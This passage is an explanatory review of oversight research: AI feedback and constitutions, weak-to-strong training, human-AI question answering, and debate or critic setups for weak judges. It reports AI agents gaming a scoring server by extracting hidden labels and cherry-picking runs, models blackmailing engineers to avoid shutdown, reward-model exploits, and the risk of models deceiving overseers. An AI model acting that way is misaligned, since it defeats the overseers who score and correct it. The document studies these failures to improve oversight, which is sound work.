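These budgets leave out the 8,000 correct labels that the small model needed to learn each task before labelling. At $1 each, those labels would cost nearly twice the largest budget in the table. The figures therefore suit a developer who already has a cheap labeller, such as the general-purpose model that Lee and colleagues used. They also apply only to moderate accuracy. Mallen and Belrose did not test which labels are best for getting a model above 99% accuracy, because the answer keys were not reliable enough to measure it. They thought correct labels might matter more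 at that level, to settle unusual cases, or less if the model already understood the task well.

### How developers use AI feedback now

Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution, but the version it published in January 2026 is very different from the 2022 list. The new document has about 20,000 words and is used in both supervised and reinforcement learning (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*). Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses the text to write training conversations and replies that fit its values, and to rank possible replies. Anthropic can use all of this material to train later versions of Claude, so AI feedback now includes writing training data as well as choosing between answers.

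The new constitution mostly explains the reasons behind the behaviour Anthropic wants, and keeps firm rules for a few especially dangerous cases. Anthropic expects models that understand the reasons to cope better with unfamiliar situations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that relying on judgement has a drawback, because a model's behaviour is easier to predict and evaluate when it follows clear rules. Similarly, when a model ranks replies, an auditor can check fairly easily whether the ranking follows a one-sentence principle, but may struggle to say whether it follows from 20,000 words of explanation.

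People still do some of the labelling. In its 2026 system card, a report on the training and testing of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes paying workers to choose between replies, evaluate safety and try to make its models misbehave.

Google DeepMind's case for AI judges depends less on price. Kenton and colleagues argue that when one attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, people cannot judge attempts fast enough for training, whatever they are paid. Automatic tests are also insufficient because they cover only part of what developers want. For example, a coding agent should write code that other programmers can maintain, but code can pass the tests and still be hard to maintain. In their view, people should design the rules, audit the results and improve the procedure instead of judging each attempt.

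The same methods have spread to other tasks that have no checkable answer. According to Lambert, developers first used AI feedback to label preferences, then to evaluate finished models, and more recently to provide rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of what a good answer should contain.

### What average preferences leave out

Matching human labels on average preference is a low standard for safety. In the best result that Lee and colleagues reported, people rated 88% of replies harmless and the other 12% harmful. The rating was also yes or no, so a mildly insulting reply would count the same as working instructions for making a poison.

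Failures much rarer than one in eight may not appear in such a test at all. The 8,135 harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected covered 24 versions of their models. With two replies in each comparison, that is about 680 replies per version. If a version gives a disastrous reply once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of seeing even one in the sample is

1 − 0.9999^680 ≈ 6.6%

If one did appear, it would count as a single lost comparison and barely change the Elo score.

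Bai and colleagues also measured harm on a scale from 0 to 4, which separates mild failures from serious ones. A model trained on crowdworkers' ratings scored the replies, and the researchers averaged the scores over 256 replies to each of 64 prompts. But this averaging also hides rare failures. If 255 replies to a prompt score 0.5 and one scores 4, the average rises only from 0.50 to 0.51.

Researchers are more likely to find rare failures if they build situations to provoke them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study that put models from several companies into fictional ethical dilemmas. Some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had been using Constitutional AI since 2023, and its Claude 4 models still showed this kind of behaviour when the company assessed them during training. Training with AI feedback had not removed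 the behaviour, though this doesn't mean that the feedback caused it.

Developers acknowledge this limit. Askell and colleagues write that training is "still far from perfect" and that a version of Claude could have harmful values, which is why the constitution puts human oversight first. Lee and colleagues recommend that trained human experts remain the standard in medicine, law and employment, where a model's mistakes can seriously harm people. Bai and colleagues also warn that when developers need less human feedback, they can more easily release a model that few people have watched closely, and so miss unexpected failures.

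The two preference studies also had no correct answers to compare with. They used human preference as the standard, so an error that appealed to both people and the AI labeller would have counted as a success. The researchers didn't set out to defeat the labeller either, and the crowdworkers who wrote provocative prompts for Bai and colleagues were attacking the assistant. Some small exploits still emerged during training. Policies in the experiments by Lee and colleagues often ended their summaries with stray full stops and spaces, possibly because the reward model scored these higher. The researchers removed the extra symbols before showing the summaries to people, so the human ratings don't reflect them.

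Lee and colleagues never used a labeller smaller than the policy. In their main experiments, the labeller was much larger. In others it was the same size, and in one it was the same model that the policy started from. People still preferred that policy's replies to the baseline's 66% of the time. Mallen and Belrose had a small model label data for one 16 times its size, but only for yes-or-no questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

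## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Mallen and Belrose had a small model label data for a much larger one, a setup they borrowed from OpenAI. Burns and colleagues had designed it to study a future in which people train models more capable than themselves, with the small model standing in for the people. They found that the large model usually became more accurate than the small one that had labelled its data, an effect they called *weak-to-strong generalisation*.

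There is some reason to expect a strong model to outperform the weaker model that labeled its training data. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some grasp of whether code does what the user asked for. It then doesn't need to learn anything new from the labels, only which of its abilities to use. But it might instead learn to predict what the weaker model would say, mistakes included, because training rewards matching the labels.

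### The 2023 experiment

The researchers trained a small model, the *teacher*, on correct answers to half of the questions in a data set. The teacher then labelled the other half, and got some of them wrong. The researchers trained a larger model, the *student*, on those labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. The share of the gap recovered is 0% if the student scores the same as the teacher and 100% if it scores the same as the copy trained on correct answers.

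All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had so far learned only to predict text. This training took about ten million times as much computing power for the largest model as for the smallest. The researchers tested the models on 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, science, ethics and common sense, on chess puzzles, and on the human preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

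| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | A "confidence loss": from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, up to 40% or more when teacher and student were close in size | Going up in small steps, through models of intermediate size |
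| ChatGPT preferences | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies, without the preferences: 10–20 percentage points more |

In chess, results were worse when the gap between teacher and student was wider. Some students with very weak teachers chose worse moves than they had before training on the teacher's labels. The share of the gap recovered does not measure this decline, because it compares the student with its teacher rather than with the same model before that training.

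Training in smaller steps improved results on the puzzles. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. With two intermediate models, accuracy kept rising with the size of the student instead of levelling off. The approach helped only slightly on the yes-or-no questions and not at all on the preference data, where wide gaps between the labelling model and the student had not reduced the share recovered.

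The poor result on preferences matters most for oversight, because developers train policies against reward models. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately their reward models predicted people's choices, but did not train a policy against any of them. The experiment therefore does not show how accurate a reward model built from weak labels would remain once a policy was trained against it.

### How the confidence loss works

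Plain training pulls the student's answer towards the teacher's label. The confidence loss pulls it towards a mixture of that label and the student's own verdict:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's verdict

Here 1 means yes and 0 means no. The teacher's label is a probability, but the training procedure rounds the student's prediction to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

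Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 70% and the student leans towards "no". Plain training pulls the student towards 0.7, which is a yes. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, which is a fairly confident no. Even if the teacher were certain of "yes", the target would be only 0.25. The teacher has the most influence early in training, when the student is still learning what the task is, and the student's own judgement counts for more later.

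The students' answers fit this explanation. Students trained with the confidence loss agreed with their teachers less often, mainly because they copied fewer of the teachers' mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, a student's answers matched the correct ones more often than they matched the labels it had trained on.

The procedure strengthens the student's confident beliefs whether or not they are correct. It helps when the student is usually right where it disagrees with the teacher. When student and teacher were close in ability, it made results slightly worse. The rounding also relied on the researchers knowing that half of the correct answers were "yes", so this version of the method suits questions with only a few possible answers.

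### When a student copies its teacher's errors

The blog post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), which shares its title with the paper, compares the student model to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who expects grammatical sentences can't predict the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught.

A student can outperform its teacher only if the teacher's errors are hard to predict. Suppose a teacher labels 100 similar questions and gets 20 wrong. If the 20 are scattered at random, the student's best guess for each question is the answer the teacher gives to most questions like it, and the student may get all 100 right. If the 20 are exactly the questions containing the word "not", the student can learn to give the wrong answer whenever that word appears. It then matches its labels perfectly and gets 80 right, the same as its teacher.

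Burns and colleagues confirmed this with artificial teachers. In one test, they built the teacher from a subset of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly, and the student barely improved on it. When they replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random mistakes to the first teacher's labels, the student corrected the random mistakes but still repeated the teacher's own.

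The most extreme test made copying trivial by adding the teacher's opinion to every question: "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" This cut the average share of the gap recovered from around 20% to about 0.2% with plain training, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss.

Later theoretical work examines what stops a student from copying its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three earlier explanations: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training includes stronger constraints against fitting every label, or its training stops before it has absorbed the errors. It adds a fourth, that a limited number of labels may not contain enough information to reproduce the teacher exactly. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest,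 so the most accurate teacher is not always the best one.

More training can therefore make a student worse. On the preference data, when the gap between student and teacher was wide, the student's accuracy against the correct answers often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. On the yes-or-no questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It also finds that the teacher's confidence needs to be well calibrated, so that when it is 70% sure, for example, it is right about 70% of the time.

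Burns and colleagues found that discarding the labels the teacher was least sure of helped only when the labels were very poor, with an accuracy of around 60%. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt to learn which weak labels to trust. According to the paper, confidently wrong labels can cause a student to fail completely on data unlike its training examples.

Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. This may not hold when people are the teachers. Language models are trained on large amounts of human writing, so a very capable one may easily predict what a person would say, including the person's mistakes. The students in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting small models. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be too optimistic for this reason.

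"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" raises a second doubt, that the students may already have seen people answering similar questions correctly in their training text. The 2025 blog post argues that in many fields the method may therefore be limited to the best human performance in that text. An experiment with images partly answers the doubt. A vision model that had learned only from unlabelled pictures was trained on labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student reached 64.2%, which recovered 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet and the 74.9% ceiling the student reached with correct labels. Its abilities did not depend on having seen labelled examples, but people recognise objects in pictures well, so the experiment does not show whether the method works on tasks beyond human ability.

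### AI agents search for better methods

In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own workspace, and shared findings on a forum. The teacher was a Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. Their task was to choose the better of two chat replies. The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server, which returned the share of the gap recovered.

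Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model use, or about $22 per agent-hour. The comparison isn't quite even, since the agents were free to invent methods and the researchers were tuning published ones.

The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still recovered almost three times as much as the human baseline.

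Several of the agents' methods, like the confidence loss, used the student's own judgments. One, which recovered 93% of the gap, showed the student each pair of replies in both orders and rewarded it for confidently choosing the same reply both times. Another, which recovered 78%, estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong by comparing the teacher's confidence with the strong model's judgment of the same pair. It then replaced the labels with its best estimates, trained the student on them, and repeated the process.

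The 97% probably overstates how well the best method works in general. The agents could submit unlimited predictions, so they were choosing methods by their scores on the same test that produced the final figure. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this "essentially" turned the test data into validation data, which researchers use for tuning.

Results on other tasks are more informative. The researchers applied two of the methods to checking maths answers and computer code, changing only their settings. The best one recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in code, still about double the human baseline. The other recovered 75% in maths but made results worse in code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker for code.

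The 78% method was less successful on a production model. When the researchers used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 on preferences between chat replies, the score improved by half a point, which is within the noise. The technical report identifies the method as the one that had recovered 78%, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective, so the trial gives no evidence about how the 97% method would do at that scale. Wen and colleagues think the trial failed because they asked Sonnet 4's base model to choose immediately between two replies, and its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They did not try letting it reason first.

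### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and had the student pick that answer without using the teacher at all.
- In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model, and which of those groups contained more correct ones.
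- Some trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result, and built the next round on it.
- Others extracted correct labels from the scoring server. They changed their answer to a single question and checked whether the score went up, concentrating on the five questions they were least sure about.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. A separate set of harder questions didn't expose the shortcuts in maths and coding, because the same shortcuts worked on those questions too. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries, and it recommends that people inspect the methods as well as the results.

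The agents were optimising against a grader that had the correct answers. Nobody would have such a grader for the problem that weak-to-strong research is meant to address. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search cheaply for training methods when a reliable score exists, but weaker evidence that the methods they find would work without one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten measurable kinds of misbehaviour in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

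### Suggestions in place of labels

A weak model may be able to give useful advice on a problem it can't solve. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it. The comment could be as general as a reminder to check a missing condition.

The first experiments gave a stronger model comments from a weaker one, without any training. On a test of following instructions, a model with 14 billion parameters improved from 61.6% to 72.1% with comments from a model about a quarter of its size. On difficult science questions, it improved only from 50.5% to 52.0%. In another pair, the weak model solved 40% of a set of 60 competition maths problems, and its comments raised the stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

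Some of the improvement may come from the second attempt rather than the comments. When the researchers gave the strong model up to 16 attempts at each instruction, at least one succeeded on 77.8% of instructions without comments and 90.8% with them. They then reused bad comments, choosing ones that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one where they could find any, and the strong model still reached 88.0%. On the science questions, however, bad comments removed the whole gain. The researchers did not test how well the strong model revised its answers without any comment.

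They then trained the strong model to work without the critic. For each useful comment, they trained the model so that the probabilities it gave to each next word without seeing the comment moved closer to those it gave when it could see the comment. After each round, the model wrote new answers and the critic commented on them.

This raised the instruction-following score from 61.6% to 68.7%. The science score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The science test had only 121 questions, so the final gain is little more than one more correct answer.

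Jin and colleagues supplemented the weak model's supervision by keeping a comment only if it passed a relevance check and the revised answer was correct. This requires some way of knowing the correct answer, so their method addresses a different problem from the 2023 experiment, where the student never saw which labels were right. They also do not report the performance ceiling set by training on correct answers, so readers cannot calculate what share of the gap the method recovered.

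### Is this an alignment method?

Burns and colleagues see weak-to-strong training as one possible part of a plan for aligning very capable models. Developers might use it to get a particular judgement from a model, such as whether code contains a backdoor, and then use that judgement to train other models. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post by one of the paper's authors, uses truthfulness as an example. People would label questions they can answer, in the hope that the model learns to tell the truth about questions they can't.

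*Scalable Oversight and Weak to Strong Generalization* argues that weak-to-strong training complements methods such as debate. Those methods aim to strengthen the overseer, while weak-to-strong methods aim to make the student learn better from a weak overseer, so a developer could use both.

Sceptics object that "weak-to-strong generalisation" refers to a problem or an effect, not a technique. It becomes a technique only when someone specifies who provides the labels and how the training uses them. Sceptics also question the need for weak labels, because if the strong model isn't deceptive, developers could ask it to label the data.

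The 2023 results give this second objection some support. For the largest models, five correctly answered examples in the prompt often worked about as well as full training on correct answers, so their knowledge was fairly easy to draw out. But the examples still needed answers from some source, and the models did worse when those answers came from the weak teacher. Developers who ask the strong model directly also have no independent way to check its answers.

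Both sides of this argument assume that the strong model isn't deceptive. Burns and colleagues say their plan assumes that a model that has only learned to predict text will be intelligent but have no long-term goals of its own, and so no reason to behave well during training and differently afterwards. They don't claim the assumption is true, and their experiment doesn't test it. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) raises the possibility that a strong student could behave well in areas its teacher understands and badly in areas the teacher doesn't, and reports that this problem grew with the capability gap between them.

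A student can recover most of the gap and still have a serious fault, even if it isn't deceptive. Suppose a teacher judges whether code changes are safe and is right about 80% of them. It approves every change that contains one particular kind of hidden security hole, and these make up 1% of all changes. A student corrects all the teacher's other errors but copies this one, so it is right about 99% of changes. If the ceiling is 100%, the student has recovered (99 − 80) / (100 − 80), or 95%, of the gap, but an attacker who knows about this kind of hole can get a change containing it approved every time.

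Researchers who had correct answers could find this fault by testing the student on that kind of change, but otherwise they would have to guess which changes to test. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) built data sets in which another feature stood out more than whether a statement was true. All the methods it studied for drawing out a model's knowledge without reliable labels did worse on these data sets, and combining several predictors fixed only part of the problem.

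## Does a second model help a weak judge?

In weak-to-strong training, developers try to stop the student from copying the overseer's mistakes. They could instead try to reduce those mistakes by giving the overseer a second model's help. The easiest way to test such help involves no training. Researchers have a judge answer questions with known answers, both with and without the help, and compare the scores.

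### People with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran an early test of this kind, the sandwiching experiment in which non-experts worked with a chat model. One group answered exam questions ranging from school to professional level. The other answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. The model had the whole text.

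| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| The model, with the best prompting tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. The participants attributed this to careful questioning. On the exam questions, they asked for individual facts before asking about the whole problem, and asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question. They also restarted the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. On the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

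They still sometimes trusted the model too much. The group's combined vote reached the highest confidence level, 99%, on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but about one in five of those answers was wrong. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not reliable enough for high-stakes use.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and found reason to doubt that careful questioning produced the gain. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly. They did best on questions where they sent no messages. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

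Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others. Simple arithmetic shows how much this could achieve. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions with four options each, and a model is right about 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person gets 40 right and guesses another 15, for a total of 55. The model gets 60. Together they get

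40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76

These scores are close to the real ones, although the person has not examined a single argument.

The advantage disappears as the model improves. Suppose a later model knows everything the person knows and also gets 54 of the other 60 questions right. It scores 94 with or without the person's help, because the person can't correct any of its six mistakes.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People probably talk longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern even if they questioned the model well. Recchia and colleagues claim only that deferring may explain some of the gain. They did not find this pattern in the story questions, where few people could have known the answer in advance but anyone could check a quotation against the text.

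### Checking an answer that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few people could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two options, and the model answered about 75% of them correctly.

In the smaller experiment, which Recchia and colleagues describe in an extended version of the paper, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after chatting with GPT-3.5. Their score rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's own 75%. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both options before chatting. They scored 73% after the chat, and the other half scored 69%. This difference was not significant overall, but people who had read the arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong.

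In 72 cases, a participant chose the right answer even though the model had originally given the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the chat. In 40, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that these methods would not work against a model that deceived people consistently.

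The main experiment gave people more time and better pay. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of questions to guide their research. People with the list scored 73%, and people without it scored 74%. Ten others, who never saw GPT-4's answers, scored 73% by searching the web. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have given a score of 75%.

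Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. When they found no contrary evidence, many took that as confirmation. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This happened partly because of the suggested questions, only 39% of which experts thought were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

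This is a problem for any overseer who knows or can guess what the model's answer would be. Someone checking whether a highly capable model is trustworthy can guess that its answer would be yes, and may already be inclined to believe it.

Recchia and colleagues tested only simple kinds of help, not multi-round debates. Recchia, with Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, also studied debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

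### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues before the judge without an opponent. Many studies tell the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it scores 50%, which makes consultancy easy to beat. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for the answer it prefers, so trusting a good model works fairly well. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a leading model.

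The early successes came from the easier comparison, debate against consultancy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people judge questions about a story that only the debaters or consultant could read, and the judges were more accurate with debate than with a consultant. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in consultancy happened because the consultant hid the relevant evidence. Khan, Hughes and colleagues also found an advantage for debate in 2024. Their judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

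*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended these tests to maths, coding and logic, using weak AI models as judges. Debate still beat consultancy, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge could see everything, the results were mixed. Some of debate's early advantage therefore came from finding evidence for the judge, which is little help to a reviewer who already has the online shop's code.

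The judges in the 2023 experiment also had no strong opinions about the stories, but later studies used topics on which people do. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63% to 70% after a debate and fell from 61% to 60% after a consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate, while consultancy made no significant difference. This is a real improvement, but 58% is still a poor score when there are only two options.

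AI judges had less room to improve because they started at about 85% without an assigned belief. Debate raised GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the drop was not statistically significant. Most other AI judges showed no gain comparable to that of the human judges.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated what determines whether a judge benefits from debate. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from coloured grids. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it. The same model, acting as critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution and explained why. After two rounds of rebuttals, a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with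 open consultancy, in which the solver defended its own solution without a critic. The judge could see the problem and the solution throughout.

They scored the judges with a measure called *macro-F1*, because accuracy can flatter a judge that approves everything. Each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "wrong", first gets its own score:

F1 = 2 × right uses / (2 × right uses + wrong uses + missed uses)

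Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "wrong". Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 70%. Its F1 is 140/170 = 0.82 for "correct" but 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A second judge approves 50 of the correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is also 70%, but its F1 scores are 100/130 = 0.77 and 40/70 = 0.57, so its macro-F1 is 0.67. The second judge is more useful as an overseer because it catches mistakes.

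On three of the five pairs of models, debate raised macro-F1 by 0.14 to 0.16 over consultancy. The gain on one of these pairs, which worked on code, fell from 0.14 to 0.07 when the judge had simpler instructions. The other two pairs showed no significant change. Elasky and colleagues added three tests on maths in their blog post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, revised in June 2026. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 for each kind of help.

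| Task | Solver and critic / judge | Solution only | Solution and its defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
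| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Where debate helped on code and logic, the judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many correct ones as before. For training, this is more useful than rejecting fewer correct solutions, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model being trained to repeat it.

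In the maths results, whether debate appears to help depends on what it is compared with. With the gpt-oss models, debate beat consultancy by six points, but the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. The solver's defence had misled the judge, and the critic only offset this effect.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the pairs where debate helped on code and logic, the judge gave the same verdict after a single critique as after a full debate in 94–99% of cases. A developer who wants a better label can therefore use one critique and skip the rebuttals.

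### What predicts whether the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when two conditions held:

- The critic was better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution.
- The judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

In every pair, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them. Debate still failed in some pairs, so this advantage was not enough on its own.

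The researchers reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see whether the judges had checked the claims themselves. Where debate helped, the judges had done so in 91–100% of these verdicts when there was a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked the claims in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge also checked less often when it could read a critique.

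Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In all five, the conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic against the judge before relying on debate. But that test requires some correct answers, so developers who have none can't run it on the tasks where they most need help.

Even the judges that benefited may not have been very independent. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The drop may be partly because critics make more mistakes on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably "just rubber stamping", despite instructions to check for itself. The high rates of checking don't contradict this, because they cover only correct verdicts.

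The judge and critic also came from the same model family in every pair. One reader of the post pointed out that they may therefore miss the same errors.

### Objections to the measure and to the critic

Another reader, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 might favour debate unfairly. Judges tend to score higher on it when they use both verdicts, and they tend to agree with a consultant. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50 when it approves half of them, but only about 0.40 when it approves 90%. Debate could therefore raise the score without making the judge better at spotting mistakes.

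Elasky and colleagues agreed that the measure had this weakness and calculated how much it mattered. For the larger Qwen pair on code, they considered hypothetical judges that approved solutions at random, but as often as the real judges did. These judges scored 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a difference of about one point. The real judges' scores differed by 14 points.

They also recalculated the results with *Youden's J*, which adds the share of correct solutions the judge approves to the share of wrong ones it rejects, then subtracts 1. Any judge that ignores the solutions scores 0 on average, however many it approves. In the earlier example, the judge that approved everything scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the more careful one scores 0.71 + 0.67 − 1 = 0.38. Debate had raised macro-F1 in five of the eight tests, and it still had a significant advantage in all five. Plain accuracy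 also rose, but by less: about 11 points on each logic test and 8 on code for the larger Qwen pair.

The same reader objected that this was not really debate, because the critic was free to agree with the solver. The setup sounded to them like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra help. Oversight researchers need to know what happens when each side is trying to win. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their version was not adversarial. They had let the critic choose its side so that the comparison with open consultancy would be fair, and they plan to train models in both kinds of debate. Their results are good evidence for asking a capable model for a second opinion, but they don't show that a judge can cope with a critic that will say anything to win.

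### Picking the best of many answers

In 2026, the research organisation Arcadia Alignment tested a more adversarial critic. The researchers also put some optimisation pressure on the judge by having a model write many answers and selecting the ones the judge rated highest, rather than training the model.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The critic had orders to attack every solution, right or wrong. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver drew *n* solutions at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and submitted the one with the highest score. If rank 1 is the lowest score and rank 50 the highest, the chance of submitting the solution with rank *r* is

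(r/50)^n − ((r − 1)/50)^n

The answer the judge scores highest has a 2% chance of appearing in one draw, 18% in ten and 33% in twenty. The researchers could strengthen the critic similarly, by choosing the critiques that lowered the judge's score the most.

The experiment used 28 questions on programming, grid puzzles and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. On the programming questions, picking solutions by the judge's score alone led to solutions that were more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic stopped this, and rebuttals raised accuracy further. On the grid puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points even without a critic, and rebuttals again helped. On the proofs, a critic helped but rebuttals hurt. Giving the solver extra space to think did not explain the gains on programming and puzzles, but on proofs it worked better than debate.

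Choosing the strongest critiques made no detectable difference overall. In a follow-up, one of the researchers found that extra critiques helped mainly when the judge's scores were averaged across the critiques. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions with rebuttals. The researchers suggest that their questions may have been too easy, or the pressure on the solver too weak, for a stronger critic to matter.

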